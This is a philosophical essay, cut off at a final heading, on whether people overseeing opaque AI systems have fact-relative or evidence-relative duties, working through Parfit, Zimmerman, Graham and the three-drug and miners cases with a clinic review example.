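# Whether the duties of people overseeing opaque AI depend on the facts or on the evidence

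## What is being asked, and of whom?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people watch an AI system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer may have the power to stop a harmful output but no way of knowing which outputs are harmful. This raises a question that philosophers have disputed for about a century, which is whether a person's duties depend on the facts or on the evidence she has. They also disagree about whether anyone can have a duty she cannot know about.

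Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to answer patients' written questions. An overseer reads each answer before it goes out and can pass, hold or block it. Today's batch contains a hundred answers. She knows that exactly one of them gives advice that would injure a patient who followed it, but she doesn't know that it is number 62. The harmful answer reads like the rest, the reasoning the system prints beside it looks just as sound, and nobody at the clinic can find a telling difference in the system's internal workings. What should she do?

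### Oversight and opacity

The clinic's overseer fits the definitions that researchers now use. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, is the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, usually while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions as the grounds for intervening. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers should detect malfunctions, flag inaccurate outputs and recognise outputs that threaten fundamental rights, such as discriminatory ones. All of this assumes that the overseer can recognise a problem when she sees one.

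Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make that presupposition explicit. They argue that an effective overseer has causal power (some action open to her would avert the risk), self-control (she can carry that action out), fitting intentions (she wants to) and epistemic access (she knows that the risk is imminent and which action would reduce it). The overseer at the clinic meets the first three conditions, but her epistemic access is partial. She knows that the batch contains a danger and that blocking all hundred answers would remove it, along with ninety-nine useful answers. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge to achieve the relevant objectives, not perfect knowledge. She therefore knows enough if the clinic's only objective is to prevent injuries, but not if it also wants the useful answers to reach patients.

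A system is opaque to an overseer when she cannot tell from its outputs, its stated reasoning or its internals whether a given output is harmful. Opacity therefore depends on the overseer as well as the system. A cardiologist might notice an error about heart drugs that the overseer misses, and a better test might let the overseer catch it next month. Opacity is also narrower than the common complaint that nobody understands how neural networks work, since a person can check a system's arithmetic without knowing how the system works. Real overseers catch some errors and miss others, so the clinic is a limiting case.

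### Three senses of "ought"

The philosopher Derek Parfit held in *On What Matters* (2011) that "wrong" and "ought" each have several senses, which people confuse. *Not knowing everything that matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if her beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if she believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

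In the fact-relative sense, the overseer ought to block answer 62 and pass the other ninety-nine, even though she doesn't know that 62 is the wrong one. In the belief-relative sense, what she ought to do depends on what she believes. If she believes, despite the evidence, that the system has stopped making mistakes, she ought to pass the whole batch, and if she believes without grounds that number 17 is the wrong one, she ought to block number 17. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to do whatever her evidence supports. Her evidence about each answer is the same, so she ought to treat them all alike unless she has a separate reason to single a few out, such as having time to send only ten to a specialist.

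Calculating expected value is one way to work out what the evidence supports. In *What We Together Do*, an early draft, Parfit (1988) described the method on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. They multiply the value of each possible effect by its chance and add up the results. In his example, an act has a 50 percent chance of saving twenty people and a 20 percent chance of killing five, so its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9 lives. For the clinic, if a useful answer counts as 1, a blocked answer as 0 and an injury as −200, passing any single answer has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01. That is worse than blocking it, so the overseer ought to block all hundred. If the injury is only a tenth as bad, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, and she ought to pass them all. The verdict depends on how bad the injury is, but neither calculation singles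 out number 62.

Parfit's 2011 definition suits an agent whose evidence misleads her, but it works poorly for the overseer, whose evidence is only incomplete. She believes, correctly, that one of the hundred answers is harmful. Under the definition, she ought to do whatever would be right in the fact-relative sense if her well-founded beliefs were true. Since they are true, the answer is still to block number 62 alone. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, raises this difficulty with a parallel case about a rescue. Parfit's older draft avoids it by defining an act as subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what she has reason to believe at the time. On this better wording, an evidence-relative duty is determined by what the agent's evidence supports, including what it leaves uncertain.

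Objectivism holds that moral obligation, in the sense that matters when one is deciding, is fact-relative. Prospectivism holds that it is evidence-relative. Michael Zimmerman uses the name "prospectivism", but many authors write "perspectivism" instead. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, which offers a qualified defence of objectivism, illustrates the difference with an example. Chen can flip a light switch to help someone look for a wallet. All her evidence indicates that the light will come on and nothing else will happen, but the switch is connected to a bomb, and flipping it will kill twenty people. Objectivists generally hold that Chen would act wrongly in flipping it, which their opponents generally deny.

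Unlike Chen, the overseer knows that the danger exists. So even on the prospectivist view, her ignorance of which answer is harmful does not by itself make it permissible to pass everything. Facts also matter to prospectivists. Graham points out that Zimmerman lets the options an agent really has bear on what she ought to do. If the clinic's block button does nothing, then blocking is not one of the overseer's options, however sure she is that it works.

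The belief-relative view has had defenders too, but it is the least promising of the three for someone whose job is to look for problems. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that it seems to let a person escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth, even when she has overwhelming evidence for it. An overseer who had talked herself into trusting the system would then have done nothing wrong.

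### Duty before the event, blame after it

Suppose she passes the batch, and a patient who follows answer 62 ends up in hospital. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew, what she could have known and how much care she took. What she ought to have done is a separate question, and it was the only one of the two she faced when she started work that morning.

Objectivists rely heavily on the difference between acting wrongly and being blameworthy, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1912. In Graham's example, a man leaves a cloakroom with somebody else's jacket, which is identical to his own. He has violated the owner's right, but indignation would be out of place because he had no way of knowing. An objectivist can likewise say that the overseer acted wrongly in passing number 62 but is blameless. Graham adds that Chen would deserve blame for *refusing* to flip the switch, since for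 all she knows she would be refusing to do a favour that requires no sacrifice from her.

Blameworthy conduct can also turn out well. The Philosophers' Magazine describes someone who takes candy from a baby for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He acts selfishly but saves the baby's life. An overseer who approves a batch without reading it, when it happens to contain nothing harmful, is in much the same position.

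Philosophers separately disagree about what a person must know to deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. The entry treats John's act as objectively wrong and discusses what he had to be aware of to be blameworthy for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists possible requirements, from awareness that the act is wrong, all things considered, down to a mere capacity to notice the features that make it wrong.

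Much of the writing on opaque AI concerns responsibility of this kind. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility rather than "responsibility gaps", which are harms for which nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control or knowledge. Neither position determines what an overseer should do beforehand. If she lacked the knowledge that blame requires, nobody should blame her, but it follows that she had no duty only if every breach of duty is blameworthy, which objectivists deny.

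### One "ought" or several

Parfit thought that we should use all the senses of "ought" he distinguished, because otherwise "we and others may needlessly disagree". This suggests that objectivists and prospectivists may each be right about a different sense, and so may not actually disagree.

A colleague might draw this distinction for the overseer in the case where an injury would be very grave. He would tell her that she ought to block all hundred answers in the evidence-relative sense, but ought not to in the fact-relative sense, since ninety-nine of them are harmless and patients are waiting for them. Both statements are true, but she knew them already and still has to decide what to do with the answers.

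Kiesewetter argues that the dispute is more than verbal. A person can consistently believe that she ought to do something relative to one body of information and ought not to do it relative to another. But she cannot rationally intend both to do it and not to do it, so to get from belief to decision she needs a judgement about what she ought to do, full stop. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, adds that drawing the distinction a second time does not help. If she asks what she ought to do all things considered, and a colleague replies that this phrase also has two senses, the same question arises again. Graham reaches a similar conclusion by considering a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do. He argues that she has one question in mind, and that objectivists and their opponents disagree about what determines the answer. Way and Whiting (2016),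 in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, are willing to grant that "ought" may have several senses, but they still find a substantive question about which one people use when they deliberate.

Sepielli's *Subjective and Objective Reasons* compares "Debaters", who think there is a real contest over what we ought to do, with "Dividers", who accept an objective and a subjective "ought" and think there is nothing further to settle. He concedes that the two can point to different acts, but argues that they never conflict from the agent's own point of view. If the overseer were sure that she objectively ought to block number 62, she would block it without needing to consider the subjective "ought". While she is unsure which answer to block, the objective "ought" cannot guide her, which leaves her free to follow her view about the subjective one. On his account, she subjectively ought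 to do whatever would be her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do.

The awkward cases for Sepielli are those where the agent knows that the cautious act is not objectively the best one. Frank Jackson's case of a doctor choosing between drugs is one example, and blocking the entire batch is another. Sepielli answers with John Broome's comparison to sharing out goods among people. A just distribution may be nobody's favourite, but we do not think a dispute remains once we have found it, because in calling it just we have already weighed everyone's interests. Similarly, an overseer who concludes that she subjectively ought to block everything has already allowed for the fact that any given answer is almost certainly harmless.

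This seems right about the moment of decision. It is less convincing about what other people should do, and here Sepielli gives the Debaters a good reply. Whether someone acted wrongly seems to bear on whether she should apologise or offer compensation, and on whether a third party may stop her. A supervisor who has learned about number 62 and sees the overseer about to pass it may well care whether she is about to do wrong, and not only whether she is trying her best. Dividers can answer that we should ask directly who ought to apologise, compensate or intervene, in each of the two senses, and that we don't need plain "wrong" to do so. Even if they are correct, the overseer's problem remains. Dividers agree that some "ought" guides her when she is uncertain, and they have good reason to ask anyone who says that she has *no* duty which sense he means.

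### The argument

Someone might say it on her behalf, and might say it before the injury as readily as after:

1. A person has a duty only if she can know that she has it.
2. This overseer cannot know which outputs are harmful.
3. So she has no duty to block the harmful outputs.

Line 1 is the access principle, the strict form of the slogan that "ought" implies "can know". An objectivist has an obvious motive for rejecting it, since on his view number 62 may be the answer she ought to block whether or not anyone could find that out. Line 2 is stipulated to be true of the clinic, but for any actual overseer it is an empirical claim that may hold for some kinds of harm and not others.

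The step to line 3 also needs an unstated premise, that she could know of a duty to block a harmful answer only by knowing that the answer is harmful. This premise is not obviously true, since a supervisor who has traced the fault might order her to block number 62 without giving a reason. Line 3 also denies only a duty to block the harmful answers, picked out as harmful. It leaves open whether she ought to hold the batch, ask for a better test or tell the clinic that she cannot do what it hired her to do. When the injury is as grave as in the first calculation, her evidence favours blocking all hundred answers, including number 62.

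## Is it right to play safe when the best option cannot be identified?

An objectivist can accept every figure in the calculation that favours blocking the clinic's whole batch and still hold that blocking it is wrong. Philosophers have debated this position mainly through an example about a doctor and three drugs. Donald Regan described a case of this kind in 1980, and Frank Jackson gave the version with a doctor in 1991. Zimmerman then used the example in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) as the basis for his main argument that duties depend on evidence.

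### The doctor and the three drugs

Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out Zimmerman's version of the case. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is a nuisance but not dangerous. She can give him drug A, drug B, drug C or nothing. She knows that B will partially cure him and that without treatment the complaint will be permanent. She also knows that one of A and C will cure him completely and that the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. In fact, A is the cure. Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100.

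| Act | Possible outcomes on Jill's evidence | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | Complete cure or death, at even odds | −25 | 50 |
| Give B | Partial cure | 40 | 40 |
| Give C | Complete cure or death, at even odds | −25 | −100 |
| Give nothing | Permanent illness | 0 | 0 |

A and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25. Hardly anyone thinks that Jill should gamble on either of them. *Moral Decision Guides*, an article on the case, reports that virtually everyone, including the objectivist Graham, agrees that a conscientious Jill would choose B. With these values, B would still have the highest expected value if the other two drugs were less risky, as long as each had more than a one-in-fifteen chance of killing John. Yet Jill knows that B is not the best drug for him, since whichever of A and C is the cure would do him more good.

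Zimmerman turns this knowledge against objectivism. He is interested in the kind of obligation that chiefly concerns a morally conscientious person, someone who asks "What ought I to do?" because she wants to avoid doing wrong. His argument runs as follows:

1. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, all things considered.
2. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug B.
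3. If objectivism were true, a doctor who understood her duties would know that giving B was wrong, because one of the other drugs is better.
4. She would then be deliberately doing what she believed to be wrong, which line 1 rules out. So objectivism is false.

Zimmerman proposes instead that a person ought to perform the act with the greatest "expectable value". Littlejohn explains in *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice of the book, that this differs from expected value because it counts uncertainty about how good or bad an outcome would be, not only about whether it will happen. A doctor who was unsure how much a lifelong rash matters would weigh that doubt too. Jill has no such doubt, so the two values are the same for her, and she can see that giving B has the highest value.

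Some prospectivists tie duty less closely to a sum of values and probabilities. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defines the prospectively best act as the one that a reasonable person would choose given her unavoidable limits. She allows that this may sometimes mean guarding against the worst outcome, for instance when the risks fall mostly on one person or group. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, also objects to stating the view as a requirement to maximise Zimmerman's kind of value. This disagreement does not affect Jill's choice, because drug B has both the highest expected value and the best worst outcome of her four options.

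### Why a simpler case will not do

Suppose Jill could only give John drug A, which has an even chance of curing or killing him, or give him nothing. She would withhold the drug, since giving it has an expected value of −25 and doing nothing has an expected value of 0. If the drug would have cured him, objectivists must hold that she acted wrongly. But she did not believe she was acting wrongly, since as far as she knew, withholding the drug had an even chance of being the best option. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to act without any belief about whether her act is wrong, because circumstances sometimes force her to. Line 1 of his argument therefore does not apply to this case.

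Cases of misleading evidence don't help the critic of objectivism either. In one of Littlejohn's cases, a doctor gives a patient drug C, which all the evidence indicates will cure him completely, but it kills him. Objectivists can reply that she acted wrongly but blamelessly, as they do about Chen and the light switch. Many people find this verdict unappealing, but it is coherent, and the doctor never thinks that she is doing wrong.

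None of these replies works in the three-drug case. Jill has made no mistake about the drugs, and she cannot say she was trying to do what was best for John, because she knows that B is not best for him. Nor can she say she was reducing her chance of acting wrongly. As Littlejohn points out, giving B maximises that chance if objectivism is true. She would then be certain to act wrongly, whereas picking A or C at random would give her an even chance of acting rightly.

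### Two outputs, one of them harmful

An overseer can be in Jill's position with only two outputs to review, because she can release or block each one, which gives her four options. Suppose she knows that exactly one output is harmful and has the same evidence about each. Releasing the good output is worth 10, releasing the harmful one is worth −100, and blocking either is worth 0.

| Act | Value if the first is harmful | Value if the second is harmful | Expected value |
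|---|---|---|---|
| Release the first, block the second | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Block the first, release the second | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Release both | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking both has the highest expected value. But whichever output is harmful, one of the acts in the table is worth 10, and she could carry it out by pressing two buttons if she knew which two. Blocking both is therefore certain to fall 10 short of the best she could do. She knows before she starts that it is wrong according to objectivism, although it is what she ought to do according to prospectivism.

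The overseer knows that blocking both outputs is wrong by the objectivist's standard because she knows that exactly one is harmful. If each output independently had a 50 percent chance of being harmful, there would be a 25 percent chance that both were, in which case blocking both would be the best act. She would think it 75 percent likely that blocking both was wrong, but she could not be sure. With a single output, the figure would be 50 percent, as it was for Jill with one risky drug. So whether an overseer *knowingly* does wrong by this standard depends on what she knows about the batch as a whole, even if she cannot tell which outputs are harmful.

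The figure of −45 lies halfway between the values of blocking both outputs and releasing both. If the good output has value *g* and the harmful one does harm *h*, then blocking both has value 0, releasing both has value *g* − *h*, and releasing one at random has an expected value of half of *g* − *h*. A random pick is therefore always halfway between the other two options and can never beat both. If the harm were only 5, releasing both would be the best of the three, at 10 − 5 = 5, but it would still be certain to fall short of the 10 she could get by releasing only the good one. The problem therefore doesn't come from caution. As long as the values simply add up, a prospectivist who can't tell the outputs apart has no reason to treat them differently, and an objectivist will say she is knowingly doing wrong whether she blocks both or releases both.

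### Minor wrongs and grave ones

Objectivists have responded to the drug case in different ways. Mason reports that Fred Feldman discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the right thing to do is what would in fact be best. Feldman did not mean this as an instruction, and an overseer could hardly use it as one. Mason concedes that the example by itself is not an argument against him.

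Graham concedes that a conscientious doctor would give drug B but denies that this makes it right. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post on his book, summarises his view that conscientious people would take the "minorly wrong" safe bet to avoid risking a much graver wrong. They care about how serious a wrong would be as well as how likely it is. They might well accept a small wrong for certain rather than an even chance of a terrible one, much as someone might accept a small loss to avoid an even chance of ruin.

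The reply works only if wrongness comes in degrees, which is plausible enough, since killing two people is worse than killing one, though both are wrong. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, uses this idea to define an act's expected objective wrongness, which is calculated like expected value but with degrees of wrongness in place of values. Olsen supposes that giving Jill's safe drug is wrong to degree 10, while giving either of the other drugs has an even chance of being wrong to degree 0 or degree 100. The expected wrongness is then 10 for the safe drug and 50 for each of the others. Olsen is proposing a theory of subjective rightness to accompany an objective theory, not interpreting Graham, but Graham's conscientious person needs the same calculation.

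One can measure how wrong the overseer's act is by how far it falls short of the best available act. Blocking both outputs falls short by 10, whichever is harmful. If she releases one at random, half the time she releases the harmless one and there is no shortfall. The other half, she releases the harmful one and gets −100 instead of 10, a shortfall of 110. The expected shortfall is therefore 55. Releasing both falls short by 100. An objectivist who wants to minimize serious wrongdoing will therefore block both outputs, as a prospectivist will.

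On this measure, ranking the acts by least expected shortfall must give the same order as ranking them by greatest expected value. The best available act is worth 10 whichever output is harmful, so each act's expected shortfall is 10 minus its expected value: 10 − 0 for blocking both, 10 − (−45) for releasing one, and 10 − (−90) for releasing both.

Other measures could separate them. An objectivist who thought all wrongs equally serious would release one output at random, because doing so is wrong only half the time, while blocking both is certain to be wrong. That is a terrible policy for an overseer, and *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* rightly treats aiming at the greatest probability of acting rightly as a mistake. Graham can avoid it with only a modest assumption about the example, that releasing the harmful output is more than twice as wrong as blocking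 both.

An objectivist might also give more weight to harm the overseer causes than to benefits she withholds. Suppose again that the harmful output does only 5 units of harm. Releasing both outputs falls short by 5 and blocking both by 10, so a simple count of shortfalls favours releasing both. If the overseer triples the shortfall from causing harm, it becomes 15, and she will block both. A prospectivist who shares her view about harm can reach the same decision by counting the harm as −15 from the start, which makes releasing both worth −5. Zimmerman intends the term "best" to be broad enough to allow this, and he applies it to theories about rights and virtues as readily as to theories about good consequences. It is therefore hard to find a case in which Graham's conscientious person and a prospectivist with the same values must act differently. Bykvist (2018) goes further in *Some Critical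 Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, arguing that Zimmerman fails to draw a clear line between prospectivism and objectivism.

Graham's phrase "minorly wrong" suits Jill, who gives up the difference between a complete and a partial cure, but it suits the overseer at the clinic less well. If a useful answer is worth 1 and an injury −200, her best option is to pass only the ninety-nine harmless answers, for a total of 99. Blocking the whole batch is worth 0, which falls short of the best by 99. Passing the whole batch is worth 99 − 200 = −101, which falls short by 200. Blocking everything is still better than passing everything, but on this measure it is about half as wrong as sending out the advice that injures a patient. If objectivism is true, a conscientious overseer with an opaque system may knowingly do something quite seriously wrong every working day.

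### Is the advice moral advice?

Critics of objectivism often say that it offers no guidance to people who lack the facts. Graham replies with the example of a selfish woman who comes to believe that her well-being consists entirely in pleasure and the absence of pain. Her theory is objective because how well off she is does not depend on her evidence. She can still use it under uncertainty by working out how much pleasure and pain each option might bring and then applying a sensible decision theory. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person should not do the same with an objective theory of wrongness. He answers the complaint that this person would be relying on a decision theory as well as a moral one by arguing that nobody can apply *any* moral theory without some further reasoning, if only simple deduction.

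This seems a good answer to the charge that objectivism is useless, but it leaves open what kind of conclusion the overseer reaches when she decides to block both outputs. Spelman reports in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017) that Graham, in earlier work, described the "should" in "Jill should give the safe drug" as pragmatic and not moral. Spelman finds that implausible, and Mason gives a reason to agree with him. Jill obviously should not gamble, because she would be risking a patient's death for a slightly better cure, and that looks like a moral consideration. Mason infers that there are moral requirements on how to deal with uncertainty, and that the rightness of an act already takes its risks into account.

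Suppose an overseer releases one of the two outputs at random and happens to pick the good one. We would ordinarily say that she should not have taken such a chance with other people, not that she did her duty but reasoned badly. The objectivist must say that she acted rightly and explain our criticism as blame of her rather than a judgment of her act. This position is consistent, but Mason's account is simpler because it counts the recklessness against both the act and the person.

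*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* raises a different worry, that a conscientious person may not want to minimise wrongdoing at all. How wrong an act is depends on what else the agent could have done, so she can sometimes reduce her wrongdoing by losing good options. Suppose the clinic replaces the overseer's separate buttons with a single switch that releases both outputs or blocks both. She can no longer release the good one alone, so blocking both is now her best option and her shortfall drops from 10 to 0. Nobody who uses the system is better off, since both outputs are still blocked. Someone whose ultimate aim was to avoid wrongdoing would welcome the new switch, but someone who cared about the patients would not. The post concludes that a conscientious person cares about how good her options are and not about rightness as such. If so, this counts against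 Zimmerman as well as Graham, because each identifies the duty he is discussing by asking what ultimately concerns a conscientious person.

### Can a conscientious person knowingly do wrong?

Graham's reply requires him to reject line 1 of Zimmerman's argument, because Graham's conscientious doctor gives drug B while believing that it is wrong. Zimmerman calls the principle behind line 1 "Constraint #2" in his 2014 book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*. Spelman (2017), in *Review of "Ignorance and Moral Obligation", by Michael J. Zimmerman*, finds the constraint plausible but notes that the book gives no argument for it. Spelman worries that objectivists will treat their grounds for objectivism as grounds for doubting the constraint, leaving the two sides unable to resolve their disagreement.

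The constraint may get its appeal from ordinary cases, in which a person who knows she is about to do wrong can usually identify a permissible alternative. If she goes ahead anyway, she shows that she does not much care about doing wrong. Jill can't identify such an alternative. She knows that one of the other drugs would be right by the objectivist's standard, but she can't tell which, and a guess might kill her patient. Giving drug B therefore doesn't show that she doesn't care about doing wrong. Still, it is odd to picture her giving it while thinking "this is wrong", and much of the force of Zimmerman's argument comes from that oddity.

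Bykvist thinks we should give up the constraint because a conscientious person can rationally choose an option she is certain is wrong when she is uncertain about morality itself, rather than about what her options will do. A doctor might know exactly what each treatment will do but be torn between two moral theories. One theory requires treatment A and counts C as a grave wrong, the other requires C and counts A as a grave wrong, and both count treatment B as a minor wrong. She is sure that one of the theories is true, so she is sure that B is wrong, yet B seems a sensible and decent choice. If it is, then conscientious people sometimes do what they believe to be wrong, and the drug case no longer refutes objectivism.

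Zimmerman can reply that B may have the greatest expectable value for this doctor, and so may not be wrong, because expectable value depends partly on evidence about values. This defence works well if the two theories differ over how much some outcome matters. It works less well if they differ over what makes an act wrong, because a doctor who is certain that one of the two is true has already ruled out Zimmerman's account of why B is permissible. Even if she is mistaken about B, she believes that it is wrong, and the constraint concerns what a conscientious person *believes* to be wrong.

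Smith also challenges Zimmerman's premise that a conscientious person would not do what she believes to be wrong. Zimmerman accepts that such a person may risk doing wrong, and Smith asks how much risk she may take. If Jill's evidence makes it 0.9998 probable that objectivism is the correct view of duty, she must think it overwhelmingly likely that giving B is wrong, yet she would still be wise to give it. The same is true if the probability rises to 0.99998. Smith sees no reason why a conscientious person may act at that level of risk but not when she simply believes that the act is wrong.

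Overseers can meet this difficulty without doubting any moral theory. Suppose that each of ten outputs has an independent even chance of being harmful, with the same values as before. Blocking all ten has the highest expected value, but it is the best act only if all ten are harmful, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An overseer who blocks them can therefore be almost certain that she is doing wrong by the objectivist's standard, whereas she could be fully certain when exactly one of two outputs was harmful and she blocked both. It would be strange if a conscientious person could block the ten but not the two. Zimmerman might answer that at odds of 1,023 to 1 she already believes that she is doing wrong. He would then need to say at what probability belief begins, and it is hard to see why anything so important should depend on that threshold.

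Smith and Mason each raise a further doubt about the premise. Smith argues that a case with the same structure can be built against prospectivism itself, using a doctor who does not know which act her evidence favours. Mason thinks that appealing to a conscientious person cannot settle the dispute. Such a person would actually act on her own best assessment, which might be mistaken about the facts and about the evidence. Ideally, she would hope in one sense to do what is best and in another to do what is rational. Mason has no interest in making Zimmerman's argument look weak, because she is a prospectivist herself. She bases her own case for the view on the claim that risk is part of what makes acts right or wrong.

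### Whether blocking both is wrong

Littlejohn suggests that objectivists can also agree that the overseer "ought" to choose the safe option by treating this as a conditional duty. He imagines an adviser who thinks that a student should go to law school but knows that she won't. The adviser tells her to pick a highly ranked philosophy programme, and is no less conscientious for recommending what he believes is second best. An overseer might likewise think that she ought to release only the good output, but that she ought to block both given that she can't tell which is good and a wrong guess would be disastrous. The cases are not quite parallel, because the student could choose to go to law school but the overseer cannot choose to know more. Littlejohn says that objectivists would need to explain how such conditional duties work, and Zimmerman denies that appealing to them will help objectivists.

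Spelman tries to settle the matter by asking what people would admit afterwards. Suppose Jill gives drug B and then learns that A would have cured John. She might well say "I should have given him A," but she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by giving him B. Spelman concludes that "should" has an objective sense which "moral obligation" lacks, and that objectivism about obligation is false. He considers the suggestion that people are too proud to confess, and replies that even a doctor ready to admit her failings would find none to admit in this case.

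The same seems true of an overseer who learns on Tuesday which of Monday's two outputs was harmless. She may regret that it never went out, but she would be puzzled if someone asked her to admit to breaching a duty. Spelman's observation favours prospectivism only slightly, however, because saying that someone "violated an obligation" usually suggests that she was at fault. Objectivists agree that this overseer was not at fault, so they can attribute her puzzlement to that suggestion.

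Zimmerman's argument does not refute objectivism, but objectivists must either tell the overseer to gamble or grant that the act she ought to perform, in their sense, is not always the one a conscientious person would choose. Graham grants this, and his overseer blocks both outputs, just as Zimmerman's does. Zimmerman holds that she has done her duty in full, although she may be sorry that somebody went without a useful output. In Graham's view, she has knowingly done something wrong to avoid the risk of something worse, and she deserves no blame.

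The two overseers act alike, so we cannot use the drug case to determine which description is true. If blocking both outputs is wrong, objectivists need a different explanation of why, and one they offer is based on the advice that a better-informed colleague would give.

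## What speaks for duties that depend on the facts?

People who take advice from someone better informed often say they had been wrong about what they ought to do. Objectivists can accept this as literally true, because on their view the adviser has told these people about a duty they already had. Philosophers mostly discuss the point using a rescue case in Parfit's *On What Matters*, adapted from an example of Regan's.

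### The miners and the engineer

Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, all in one of two shafts. The rescuers think the two shafts are equally likely, and they have time to close only one of three floodgates.

| Gate closed | Saved if the miners are in shaft A | Saved if the miners are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Second | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Third | 90 | 90 | 90 |

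As with Jill's drugs, the safe option is certain not to be the best one, but few people would want the rescuers to guess. An engineer then arrives who knows that the miners are in shaft A and tells the rescuers, "You ought to close the first gate." This seems to be the only good advice she could give, and it seems true. Yet as she begins to speak, the rescuers' evidence still favours closing the third gate. If their duty depends on that evidence, her advice is apparently false.

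A supervisor who has traced a fault to answer 62 is in the engineer's position. When she tells the clinic's overseer, "You ought to block this one," she seems to be reporting a duty that the overseer already had before she came in, not one that begins when she speaks.

Mason discusses a short argument of this kind from Graham's earlier work. You have promised Kenneth to turn on a light at six o'clock, and all your evidence indicates that it isn't six yet. A friend who knows that it is six tells you that you are morally obliged to turn on the light. Graham holds that the friend speaks truly and that nobody who ties duties to your perspective can agree. Mason objects that the first claim begs the question, since prospectivists deny that the friend's statement is straightforwardly true. But they still need to explain why it sounds true to people who have never heard of the dispute.

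The rescuers might also reach the objectivist's verdict by reasoning, without an adviser. If the miners are in shaft A, they ought to close the first gate. If the miners are in shaft B, they ought to close the second. The miners are in one shaft or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to close the first gate or the second, and not the third. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane respond by questioning the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, denies that the example supports their conclusion. Prospectivists can reply more simply that someone who says "if they are in shaft A, we ought to close the first gate" is probably imagining that the rescuers have found out where the miners are, in which case their evidence would favour the first gate.

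### How the engineer could be right

According to Mason, Zimmerman answers that a better-informed adviser in such a case is lying, although morally she ought to lie. Mason finds this clumsy and suggests that the adviser's words are short for "the evidence from my point of view points to" closing the first gate. The rescuers would naturally ask what she knows and come to share her evidence. Kiesewetter had already objected to accounts that give advisers their own sense of "ought". If the rescuers are talking about their evidence and the engineer about hers, they don't disagree, so the rescuers would have no reason to reply, "Then we were wrong."

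According to Kiesewetter, what the rescuers ought to do depends on the evidence they have when they must act, regardless of when anyone talks about it. Suppose they have to close a gate at noon. The engineer speaks at five to twelve, so by noon they know where the miners are. Her statement is therefore literally true, and their earlier belief that they ought to close the third gate was false. The supervisor's remark about number 62 is true for the same reason, provided that the overseer hears it before she presses the button.

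This account has some independent support. If Jill knows that other people in the room can tell the cure from the poison, she will say that she doesn't know what she ought to do, rather than that she ought to give the safe drug. That makes sense if her duty depends on what she will have learned by the time she acts.

On Kiesewetter's account, the rescuers ought to close the third gate if they can't hear the engineer, or if they hear her but have good reason to distrust her. If they distrust her without good reason, they ought to close the first gate, because they are ignoring evidence they have. If she keeps her knowledge to herself and says "you ought to close the third gate", she speaks truly but misleads them, because people who say "ought" normally imply that they are using the best information they can share.

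These verdicts seem right about what the rescuers should do, but they complicate the account of what "ought" means. An engineer who can't make herself heard may well mutter that the rescuers ought to close the first gate, in the same tone she would have used if they could hear her. Kiesewetter allows her to mean that they ought to do so relative to all the facts, which is a special sense of "ought". He therefore has to treat the same words as plainly true if the rescuers hear them but true only in a special sense if they don't, whereas objectivists can give one account of both cases.

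The way people talk about advice favours objectivism only if we leave out advisers who know just a little more than the people they advise. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* points out that these advisers say "ought" just as readily. Suppose a second engineer has no idea where the miners are but knows that closing a fourth gate would save ninety-five of them whichever shaft they are in. She says, "You ought to close the fourth gate," and the rescuers take this as a correction too. If objectivism is true, her statement is false, because closing one of the first two gates would save all hundred. She also knows it is false. Objectivists must therefore explain how a knowingly false statement can be good advice, the same difficulty they raised against Zimmerman.

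### Finding a duty or making one

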